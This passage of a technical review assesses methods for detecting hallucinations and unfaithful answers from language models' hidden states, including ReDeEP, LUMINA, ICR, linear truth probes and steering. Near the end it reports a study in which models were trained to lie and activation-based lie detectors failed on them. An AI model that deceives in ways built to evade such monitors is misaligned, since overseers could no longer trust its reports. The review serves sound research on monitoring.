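In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of an answer affect these scores. They built answers from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", so that they could change one property at a time. They could alter the number, insert a word such as "probably", put a different question in the prompt, repeat the answer with conflicting numbers, or cut it off early. The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list.

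Yeats and colleagues then ran these answers through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its hidden states and attention weights. There were no supporting documents, so the altered numbers test whether a score detects factual errors. They report each result from the best of the model's 32 layers, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

On multiplication, the hidden score reached an AUROC of 0.88 for the smallest errors and 0.92 for the largest. For the largest errors in history and counting, it reached only 0.69 and 0.53, while the attention score reached 0.75 and 0.65. On a mix of the three subjects, the hidden score fell to 0.57 even for the largest errors.

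Mixing subjects can lower the AUROC of a score that ranks answers well within each subject. Suppose a correct multiplication answer scores 10 and a wrong one 11, while a correct history answer scores 5 and a wrong one 6. The AUROC within each subject is 1. When the subjects are mixed, the wrong history answer scores lower than the correct multiplication answer, so three of the four pairs of correct and wrong answers are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. In the real data, the scores of correct and wrong answers also overlapped within each subject, so the drop in AUROC was larger.

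Results for the strongest version of each change, with all subjects mixed, were:

| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Expression of doubt | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

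An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score ranks almost every incoherent answer as safer than the correct ones. Reversing the score would fix this but put the other four rows below 0.5.

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different scores respond to different kinds of hallucination. But the repeated answers are longer than the originals and the cut ones are shorter, and length alone could produce much of the pattern in the last two rows. Matrix entropy has a maximum of log m, so it can rise with the number of tokens. Repeating a sentence lowers the hidden score because the new vectors nearly duplicate earlier ones and add little volume per token. In a longer text, each token's attention weights also cover more predecessors, which tends to leave less weight on the token itself. Showing whether the scores detect incoherence would require comparing answers of equal length.

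The high scores for answers to a different question are the most relevant result for document-based systems, because a search that returns the wrong passage creates a similar mismatch. Mistakes in a single detail are much harder to detect. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM-Check's attention score across three models and four question-answering collections, and the score reached only 0.52 to 0.58.

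### Normalising against altered answers

Yeats and colleagues found a way to remove most of the differences between subjects. They make several copies of an answer with a different number in each, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the original number. If f is the score of the original answer, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the six copies, the normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / s

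Suppose an answer has a hidden score of 1.0, and its copies have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The normalised score is −4, so the original's hidden states are much less spread out than those of its copies, as expected for a correct answer. A wrong answer with a score of 1.45 and the same mean and standard deviation for its copies would get 0.5. Subtracting the mean removes the general level of scores for a subject such as multiplication or history, because the original and its copies share it.

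With this change, the mixed-subject AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. The geometry therefore contains information about small numerical errors, but differences between subjects obscure it in the raw scores.

The method requires locating the tokens that contain the answer, because changing an unrelated word would not test the answer. Yeats and colleagues knew the location from their template, and suggest that a second language model could find the answer in real text. The method also requires plausible alternatives to the answer. These are easy to make for numbers, but it is unclear which six statements would count as neighbours of "the therapy reduces mortality". An answer with several claims would need a separate set of alternatives for each claim, and the model would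 have to process every altered copy.

The choice of alternatives may also help explain the good result. If the stated number is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the six copies contains the correct number, and its low score lowers μ. The method then resembles a multiple-choice test with seven options, scored from the model's hidden states. It could be extended to documents by replacing a dose or date in the answer while keeping the evidence in the prompt, but the experiments did not include supporting documents.

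### ReDeEP

A second group of scores is meant to show where the content of an answer came from. ReDeEP computes two quantities for each answer token. The first, the external context score, is computed for a single attention head. It is the cosine similarity between the answer token's last-layer hidden state and the average last-layer hidden state of the 10% of passage tokens to which that head gives the most weight. A high value suggests that the material the head attended to is still present when the model predicts its next token.

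The parametric knowledge score applies to one MLP, which ReDeEP and several related papers call a feed-forward network. It relies on the "logit lens", a technique that applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate hidden state to get a provisional probability for every possible next token. ReDeEP does this just before and just after the MLP, and compares the two sets of probabilities by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The risk score for a token is

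risk = α Σ P − β Σ E

where P is the parametric knowledge score, summed over selected layers, E is the external context score, summed over selected heads, and α and β are positive weights. Averaging over the tokens gives a score for the answer.

Suppose an MLP changes the provisional probabilities for the Eiffel Tower's opening year from 0.7 for 1889 and 0.3 for 1925 to 0.2 and 0.8. The JSD is 0.13, and the risk rises, as it should when the prediction moves away from the evidence. But JSD is symmetric, so the score measures only the size of the change, and an MLP that made the reverse change, towards the evidence, would add just as much risk.

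Sun and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth's training responses. For 1,006 of its 1,024 attention heads, the average external context score was higher on faithful responses than on unsupported ones. MLPs in the later layers had higher parametric knowledge scores on unsupported responses. A further analysis suggested that the attention heads usually attended to the relevant material, but that the model lost it later in the generation.

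They also intervened on the model by adding noise to the attention scores of heads that tend to copy information and, separately, amplifying the later MLPs whose scores correlated with unsupported responses. Each change reduced the likelihood of the faithful responses more than the same change to other heads or MLPs did. This is good evidence that these components matter for producing faithful text, but weaker evidence that the two scores measure what their names suggest, because a component can matter for many reasons.

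In a second intervention, which worked in the opposite direction, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected MLPs whenever a token's risk exceeded a threshold. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than those of the unmodified models. This result links the score more closely to behaviour, but it depends on a single judge model.

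The better of ReDeEP's two versions reached an AUROC of 0.75 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, 0.82 with Llama-2-13B and 0.75 with Llama-3-8B. Trained probes, which learn a rule from labelled hidden states, reached at most 0.72, 0.81 and 0.71 with the same models. ReDeEP's lead was larger on a version of Dolly, a collection that includes summarisation and closed question answering, where it scored 0.74 to 0.84 and the probes scored at most 0.71.

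For the two Llama-2 models, the better version divides passages and answers into chunks and matches them using the generator's attention weights. A separate embedding model then computes the similarity between the matched chunks. This similarity is the external context score, so part of the score's performance may again come from the embedding model.

Some of the baseline results in Sun and colleagues' comparison are also doubtful. Perplexity, entropy, energy and SelfCheckGPT each have the same results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on both collections, to four decimal places. This is probably a copying error, and it affects the simplest baselines.

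### LUMINA

Yeh and colleagues criticise ReDeEP for requiring a separate choice of heads and layers for each model and dataset. LUMINA avoids this choice. To measure reliance on the evidence, it runs the same answer through the model twice, once with the retrieved passages in the prompt and once with random, irrelevant documents. It compares the two predictions for each next token using maximum mean discrepancy, which Oblovatny and colleagues applied to sets of hidden states. The comparison uses token embeddings, so moving probability to a similar token counts for less than moving it to a very different one.

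To measure reliance on memory, LUMINA applies the logit lens to every layer and records how late the final prediction appears. Let p be the model's final probability for its most likely token, pₗ the provisional probability of that token at layer l, and Hₗ the entropy of the provisional prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The "information processing rate" is

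R = Σₗ l · (1 − min(pₗ/p, 1)) / Σₗ (l/Hₗ)

with both sums running over all layers except the last. Take a model with four layers, a final probability of 0.8 and an entropy of 1 at each of the first three layers. If the provisional probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the numerator is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0 = 2.5, the denominator is 6, and R is 0.42. If they are 0, 0 and 0.2, the prediction forms later and R rises to 0.88. Yeh and colleagues interpret a late prediction as a sign that the layers are adding a lot of stored knowledge. The risk score is half of R minus half of the evidence measure, averaged over the answer.

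They compared LUMINA with ReDeEP and with length-normalised entropy, a simple token-uncertainty score. The AUROCs were:

| Data and model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
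| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

LUMINA beats ReDeEP by a wide margin on HalluRAG, a collection of free-form answers to questions with retrieved passages. But entropy nearly matches LUMINA there with Llama-2-7B, and it beats ReDeEP with all three models. On RAGTruth with Mistral-7B, LUMINA, ReDeEP and entropy are almost tied. Some of what LUMINA detects may therefore be ordinary uncertainty.

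Yeh and colleagues tried to validate their two measures by deriving and testing four predictions. For example, the evidence measure should be higher for answers written with passages than without them, and R should be higher when the passages are missing. All four predictions held in all four models, with p-values below 0.001. However, the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a tiny average difference statistically significant. Tokens from the same answer are also not independent, which exaggerates the significance further.

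Even without these statistical problems, the tests would not rule out other explanations. For example, R might rise without passages because the next token becomes harder to predict. Swapping the documents is an intervention on the prompt, so the evidence measure records a causal effect of the passages. Yeh and colleagues did not change the layers' contributions and observe the result, so the memory measure lacks similar causal support.

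A larger difficulty is that where a claim comes from doesn't determine whether the passage supports it. The model has probably memorised that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, so it may still predict "1889" when random documents replace the passage. The evidence measure would then be low and the estimated risk would rise, even though the passage supports the claim. By contrast, the RAGTruth response about ultrasound scans took its wrong range of weeks from the passage. Replacing the passage would probably change that prediction a lot, so LUMINA would measure heavy use of the evidence and lower its estimate of the risk that the answer is unsupported.

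The method is fairly robust to imperfect retrieval. Removing up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved passages and adding some of them to the random documents had little effect with three of the four models, but with Llama-2-13B the area under the precision–recall curve fell by more than 0.1.

### ParamMute and the activation gap

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler measurement from the MLPs. It counts an MLP neuron as active if its value is above zero, then computes the share of active neurons in each layer and averages it over the tokens of the answer. A layer's activation gap is the average share for unfaithful answers minus the average share for faithful ones. In Llama-3-8B, the gap was close to zero in most layers but consistently positive in a narrow band from the middle to the later layers.

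The meaning of this gap depends on how the researchers obtained the labels. They built a dataset called CoFaithfulQA from six existing question-answering collections, with about 24,300 faithful and 7,300 unfaithful examples. For each question, they first prompted the model several times without the passage and kept its most common answer. Two judge models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, then assessed whether this answer conflicted with the passage. The researchers kept a conflict only if both judges agreed, and checked some of the conflicts by hand.

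The model wrote all of these answers without the passage, so the faithful ones come from memory as much as the unfaithful ones do. The gap might therefore reflect whether the model remembered correctly, rather than whether it used memory or evidence. The mix of questions also differs between the groups, with SearchQA supplying 44% of the faithful examples but only 20% of the unfaithful ones. This could matter because mixed subjects caused problems for the hidden score, although Huang and colleagues report that the pattern holds across a range of settings.

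ParamMute tested the explanation by reducing activations in the layers with the largest activation gaps. This made the unfaithful answers less likely, as predicted. But the test compared the result only with the unmodified model, and damaging almost any part of a model can make a given text less likely. Sun and colleagues' comparison with other heads and MLPs was a better control. The full ParamMute method makes models follow supplied passages more often, but it also trains them to prefer the passage over their memory, so the improvement can't be attributed to the suppression alone. ParamMute uses the activation gap to choose which layers to suppress, and a monitor would still need a way to turn activation into a score for a single answer.

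### The ICR score

The ICR score (information contribution to residual stream) is meant to show whether attention or the MLP dominates each update. Zhang and colleagues compute it by comparing the direction of the whole update with the attention weights. Subtracting the attention output from the total update would not show which dominates, because the MLP computes its output partly from what attention has just added.

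For one token and one layer, let Δx be the change in the residual stream and xⱼ the hidden state of another token j. The projection

pⱼ = Δx · xⱼ / ‖xⱼ‖

measures how far the update moves in the direction of token j. A softmax turns the projections into positive shares that add up to 1, and the ICR score is the JSD between these shares and the attention weights, computed on the 20 tokens with the most attention. If the update moves towards the tokens that received attention, the score is low, and Zhang and colleagues infer that attention is in control. If the update goes elsewhere, the score is high, and they infer that the MLP is adding stored knowledge.

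The raw score from the best layer reached an AUROC on HaluEval of 0.77 with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.75 with Llama-3-8B and 0.73 with Gemma-2-9B. The "ICR Probe", a small network trained on the average scores from all layers, reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84 across the three models and four datasets, and beat the other detectors tested in ten of the twelve combinations. A classifier trained directly on hidden states did better on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.

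One of their own experiments casts doubt on the explanation. They replaced the attention weights with equal weights for every token, so the score measured only how evenly the update spread over the other tokens. With Gemma-2, the AUROC was still between 0.77 and 0.80, and restoring the real attention weights added only 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the signal therefore does not depend on comparing the update with attention, the comparison that is supposed to separate context from memory.

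The data also limit what the results can show about faithfulness. For TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues used questions without supporting passages, so a detector had to recognise factual errors. They did not intervene on the model and leave that to later research. Transfer was also uneven. They report that AUROC stays above 0.6 when a probe is tested on a new dataset, but their results for Llama-3 include 0.57 for a probe trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA.

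### Tracing a claim back through the model

ReDeEP, ParamMute and the ICR score all rely on the idea that attention supplies context and MLPs supply memory. This is only roughly true, since either kind of update can carry both. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, avoid this distinction by tracing each output back to the input text. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes a predicted token's score and divides it among the contributions at each layer, working backwards until every earlier token has a share.

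They then combine these shares into links between fragments of text. Unsupported fragments tended to have stronger links to earlier parts of the answer, while supported fragments tended to have stronger links to the passages. Plausibly, an answer drifts away from its source when the model continues its own text instead of returning to the evidence.

Hu and colleagues checked the links on 100 RAGTruth examples by adding or removing fragments in order of their estimated relevance. Those ranked most relevant changed the model's output much more than randomly chosen ones. This supports the claim that the links identify the text the model used, but it does not test whether heavy use of earlier answer text causes unsupported claims.

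On RAGTruth, their detector reached an F1 of 76.6% for Llama-2-7B's answers and 81.8% for Llama-2-13B's. The internal measurements are used to select which passages to pair with each claim. AlignScore, a text classifier that they trained further on the fragments selected by the links, then makes the final decision from the text. These F1 values therefore don't measure how well the links alone would separate faithful from unsupported answers.

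### Following the path of a reasoning trace

Most of the scores so far average over the whole answer, which can hide a single bad step. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, treat a chain of reasoning as a path. They average the last-layer hidden states within each step, so a solution with ten steps becomes a sequence of ten points. With their method, GeoReason, they look for the first point where the path leaves the region of correct reasoning.

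The method has two versions. The "teacher" centres each path on the average of its correct steps and rescales it by their spread. It then projects the points onto 16 directions along which first errors differ strongly from correct steps and correct steps vary little. From the projected position zₜ of each step t, it computes the length of the latest movement, ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖, and the change in movement, ‖zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂‖. It also uses the position itself, the distance from the centre and whether the path has turned sharply. A small network converts these features into a probability that the step is wrong.

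In this projection, about 84% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps. That is a tight boundary, since 61% of points in a two-dimensional normal distribution lie outside it. Later steps partly returned to the correct region even though they followed from the error, so a detector that examines only the final step could miss the error.

The teacher detected wrong steps with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.985 on ProcessBench and PRM800K, which contain mathematical solutions, and on HaluEval and TruthfulQA. But it needs the correct labels at test time, because it centres each path on the steps that people have marked as correct. This centring can reveal the labels. If the error is at step two, step one is the only correct step, so centring puts step one exactly at zero, and the teacher can recognise it without any information about reasoning.

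Alvarez and Baheri present the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, not as a usable detector. Its results are stable across models, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 when trained on one model and tested on another, and they take this as evidence that the signal belongs to the geometry of errors. The labels might also explain part of this stability, since centring on the correct steps works the same way for every model. Their mathematical guarantee that a threshold locates the first error with high probability holds only if that error moves the path far enough. They acknowledge that no method based on geometry alone is guaranteed to find an error whose hidden states look like those of correct steps.

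The student learns to imitate the teacher from raw hidden states and needs no labels when it runs. It reads the whole reasoning trace before scoring any step, so it can't stop an answer halfway through. On familiar data it reached AUROCs of 0.75 on ProcessBench, 0.998 on PRM800K, 0.88 on HaluEval and 0.965 on TruthfulQA, all higher than a linear probe. But on ProcessBench it located the first error in only 34% of cases, compared with 46% for a simple entropy score.

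The student did not transfer to other models or collections. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one of three models (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and tested it on another, its AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.59. On collections left out of training, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63.

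## Linear directions that separate faithful from unsupported answers

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples how the hidden states of good and bad answers differ. Unlike the hand-written formulas, it does not start from an idea of how errors arise, such as too much reliance on memory. The simplest probes use a single direction along which bad answers lie further out. On familiar data they do about as well as much more complex classifiers, but most of the evidence concerns true and false answers rather than faithful and unsupported ones. It is also unclear how much the model itself uses the directions that probes find.

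### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method computes the average hidden state of the faithful answers, μ0, and of the unsupported answers, μ1. Their difference, δ = μ1 − μ0, is the direction from the faithful group to the unsupported one. The risk score of a new answer with hidden state h is the dot product δ · h. Like the scores based on spread, this score has no separate term for the evidence.

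The difference of means ignores how the numbers in a hidden state vary together. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group, which LDA assumes is the same for both. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Faithful answers average (0, 0) and unsupported ones (1, 0). Within each group both numbers have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. This could happen if an answer's topic moved both numbers together, while missing support moved only the first.

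The difference of means is (1, 0), so it ignores x₂. The inverse of Σ has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere, which gives w = (2.78, −2.22). This is the same direction as (1, −0.8), so LDA ranks answers by the score x₁ − 0.8x₂. A faithful answer at (1.2, 1.5) looks unsupported on x₁ alone. But its x₂ is also high, so the topic probably explains the high x₁, and its score is 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, exactly the faithful average. If both groups have normal distributions, using w instead of the difference of means raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88, even though x₂ has the same average in both groups.

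Logistic regression finds a direction without estimating Σ. It computes a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and chooses w and b so that the training examples get probabilities close to their labels. With thousands of dimensions it can easily fit noise, so researchers usually add an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of w. A very strong penalty turns w towards the plain difference of means, and a weaker one lets it tilt. Shrinkage has a similar effect in LDA, because full shrinkage replaces Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix and w becomes parallel to δ again.

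### SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) traces this kind of detector to SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), a classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. The paper describes SAPLMA as a logistic regression in its history of the field but as a two-layer network in its results, so its SAPLMA baseline may not match the original exactly.

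Semantic entropy probes, from 2024, learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single pass. Computing it directly requires the model to answer the same question several times and an entailment model to group the answers by meaning. The entropy is high when the answers spread over several groups. If five of ten answers date the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and five to 1925, the entropy is 0.69. If all ten give 1925, it is zero, even though the date is wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probe still measures uncertainty rather than correctness, so, like SelfCheckGPT, it can miss errors that the model repeats.

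Cho and colleagues compared semantic entropy with probes trained on correctness labels, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In four models, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. The advantage disappeared on easier questions. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a method based on hidden states. Training on labelled hidden states seems to help most when a model is confidently wrong.

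### How much the difference of means captures

Lee and colleagues measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the difference of means. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a dialogue collection about faithfulness to a source. The models did not write the answers. They read good and bad answers from the datasets, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token. The results, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, were:

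| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Difference of means plus four more directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Penalised logistic regression averaged over five layers | 0.954 |

The difference of means alone achieves about three-quarters of the penalised probe's advantage over guessing. Shrinkage LDA, which also accounts for covariance, closes 73% of the remaining gap. The neural network, which has 256 hidden units and can learn a curved boundary, had an AUROC within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations. Averaging over five layers added only 0.002, but it removes the need to know the best layer in advance.

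Lee and colleagues also built twelve more elaborate alternatives, including classifiers that track changes between layers. The eleven they could test within a single dataset scored between 0.68 and 0.89. These results are a good reason to try logistic regression first, but they are weaker evidence against published detectors. The ICR Probe, for example, scored only 0.58 in their tests, but its designers meant it for answers that the model is writing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested such methods outside their usual setting.

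Answer length alone gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, so it does not explain the probes' success. The information is spread across many coordinates. Logistic regression on 100 randomly chosen coordinates, out of roughly 4,000, reached 0.84, slightly higher than the difference of means.

One of their central arguments is weaker than it looks. They conclude that δ dominates the signal because detection fell to 0.499 when they removed it from the hidden states. Removing the difference between two averages makes the averages equal. Every remaining direction then has the same average in both groups, so a linear classifier should do little better than chance, however many directions were useful before. In the two-number example, δ lies along x₁. Removing x₁ leaves only x₂, which has an AUROC of 0.5 alone, although adding it to x₁ raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The removal result is therefore consistent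 with a signal in one dimension or in hundreds. The near-tie between logistic regression and the neural network is better evidence of a simple geometry, because the network could have fit a more complex one.

### Correctness in a few dimensions

Cho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. They gave the models correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions and again took the hidden state at the last token. They reduced its dimensions with partial least squares, which finds directions along which hidden states vary with the labels. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions in every model.

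Within this small space, they compare an answer's distance from two centroids, the average correct answer μc and the average incorrect answer μi:

confidence = e^(−‖x − μc‖) / (e^(−‖x − μc‖) + e^(−‖x − μi‖))

An answer 2 units from the correct centroid and 3 from the incorrect one gets a confidence of 0.73. Confidence is 0.5 where the two distances are equal, so the boundary lies halfway between the centroids, perpendicular to the difference of means. This rule's AUROC was within 0.02 of a linear probe's across nine models. Using two or three centroids per group worsened the results, which suggests that each group forms one cluster.

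The centroid method also needs few labels. On GPT-2, it reached 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. On Qwen2-7B with 400 examples, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression.

The other dimensions may also contain information about correctness. Cho and colleagues argue that they add mostly noise, because GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. But their probe on GPT-2's full 768-dimensional hidden state reached 0.80, so overfitting is a likelier explanation for the drop. Lee and colleagues' scores also rose with more dimensions, from 0.910 with two to 0.941 with five and 0.952 with penalised logistic regression on the full hidden state. In the largest model that Cho and colleagues tested, however, two dimensions and the full probe both scored about 0.95.

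### Truth, faithfulness and new data

*The Confidence Manifold* labels answers by whether they are correct, and its formulas do not refer to supplied evidence. The TruthfulQA results of Lee and colleagues also concern truth rather than faithfulness. A perfect truth probe would flag the faithful answer "It is 350 metres tall" because it is false, and accept the unsupported claim about Eiffel's company because it is true.

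FaithDial comes closer to testing faithfulness, and the best single-layer probes scored 0.951 to 0.957 on it. But measuring faithfulness requires giving the model both the source and the reply. Lee and colleagues say only that the hidden state comes from the end of "each input sequence", so it is unclear whether the input included the source. If it didn't, the probes must have used other differences between the two kinds of reply, such as their style.

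The directions for truth and faithfulness differed in these experiments. Across the three models, the cosine similarity between the TruthfulQA and FaithDial directions was only 0.12 to 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves by question category, the directions for the two halves had a similarity of about 0.85. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different geometry. But the two halves also share a format and a labelling method, so the comparison can't show whether the TruthfulQA and FaithDial directions differ because of the kind of error or because of how the datasets were made.

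A probe trained on one dataset may work poorly on another. After Lee and colleagues adapted probes for Mistral-7B with 500 examples from the new dataset, the average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes originally trained on that dataset. Cho and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 when they trained on TruthfulQA and tested on three other question sets. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models, but barely helped the older GPT-2 models.

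Changing the prompt can also change the direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on statements alone with probes trained on the same statements after an instruction to judge their correctness. On factual questions, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. On arithmetic, a probe trained on the statements alone did worse when the instruction was present but still partly worked. An operator who rewrites a system prompt may therefore need to retrain the probe.

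A small pilot by Lee and colleagues gives the most worrying result for a monitor. They computed a difference-of-means direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from ready-made TruthfulQA answers, then applied it to 817 answers that the model wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. On ready-made answers, the same kind of direction had reached 0.815 with the base version of the model, and the best single-layer probe for the instruction-tuned version had reached 0.943. The pilot covers only one model and one dataset, and a direction fitted to the model's own answers might work well. But a high score on ready-made answers is weak evidence that a monitor will work on answers the model writes itself.

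### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, a hidden state might record that a claim is false as a by-product of processing the text, while other parts of the hidden state determine the next word. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state during a run and observe whether the answer changes.

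Ablation removes a hidden state's component along a direction. If u is a direction with length 1, the new hidden state is h′ = h − (h · u)u. For example, ablating u = (1, 0) from h = (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αu, so α = 2 changes the same h to (5, 2). Both tests need controls, such as making the same change along random directions.

Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. Steering towards correctness lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and steering the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions and directions orthogonal to the probe's changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models gave similar results. Lee and colleagues report that removing their direction improved Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA, and that strengthening it made them worse. These directions can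 therefore influence answers, although the effect in Cho and colleagues' test was modest, since the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

They also tried to measure how many dimensions have a causal role. They swapped a small part of the hidden state between a correct and an incorrect example, and searched for the part whose swap best reversed the prediction. This worked best with one to five dimensions in the five models they tested. But they describe what changes as "predicted correctness", so the test may be better evidence about how correctness is read than about what text a model would write.

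Steering is also limited because it shows only that a push along a direction can change an answer, while errors may ordinarily arise another way. Ghosh (2026) tested this by ablation in a forum post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. He asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then endorsed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction as the answers, so the probes appeared to track a change in what the models treated as true.

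When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised endorsement from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction of that effect would leave endorsement at 57%. A separate probe at the answer position correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in these four model families and less certain about the mechanism. He tested only linear probes, so the models might use the same information in a form these probes don't capture.

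*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also used linear truth probes to test whether role-play changes what a model represents as true or only what it outputs. The study compared claims that a historical figure would have believed with claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected, according to a forum post about it, *When role playing do models believe what they say*. Both kinds of claim are false today, so a difference between their probe scores would reflect the persona rather than present-day truth.

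Research on lying gives a further reason for caution, because it shows that a probe that detects false statements produced in one way can fail on those produced in another. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models that they had trained to say the opposite of what their hidden reasoning stated. Every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney et al. conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. An unsupported answer needn't involve a lie, so the study didn't test faithfulness monitors directly.

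### Shared concepts in stated reasoning

The same gap between reading and use appears in tests of the second sense of "faithful", in which a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions from four datasets, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They then compared the hidden states at the answer position for the cases where the two answers agreed.

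Wang and colleagues made the comparison with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They subtracted the features active in both runs from the hidden state of the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is an effect of 0.5. Removing these shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost none.

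Overlap between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if overlap and effect were unrelated. Two hidden states can therefore be similar without that similarity determining the answer.

The controls don't fully establish that features are important because they are shared. Removing the same number of the strongest features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. If the two sets largely overlap, the shared features may matter mostly because they are strong.

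### Alarms and explanations

A hospital that wants to hold back doubtful answers needs a score that ranks its own system's answers well, whether or not the model uses the direction behind the score. A by-product of an error can be as good a warning as its cause, as long as the by-product and the error keep occurring together. Ghosh's persona experiment and the failed transfers suggest that they may not when the prompt, the documents or the type of error changes. The hospital can address this by testing the probe on labelled answers that the deployed model wrote with its usual prompt and documents.

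The hospital needs more evidence if it wants to correct answers by steering or to explain why an answer went wrong, for example that the model relied on memory instead of the guidelines. A suitable experiment would remove the direction while the model answers from documents, count the unsupported claims, and compare that count with the count after removing random directions. The steering and ablation experiments of Lee, Cho and Ghosh all tested truth or a persona's beliefs, so they do not show whether any direction helps keep an answer faithful to its documents.

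## Using a second model to read the answer

LatentAudit, ReDeEP and LUMINA all need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which closed models don't provide. Observer probing instead applies a probe to the hidden states of a separate observer model as it reads the answer. Its good results also weaken the explanation that hidden states reveal errors because they record the generator's own awareness that it is making something up.

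### How the Grounding Probe works

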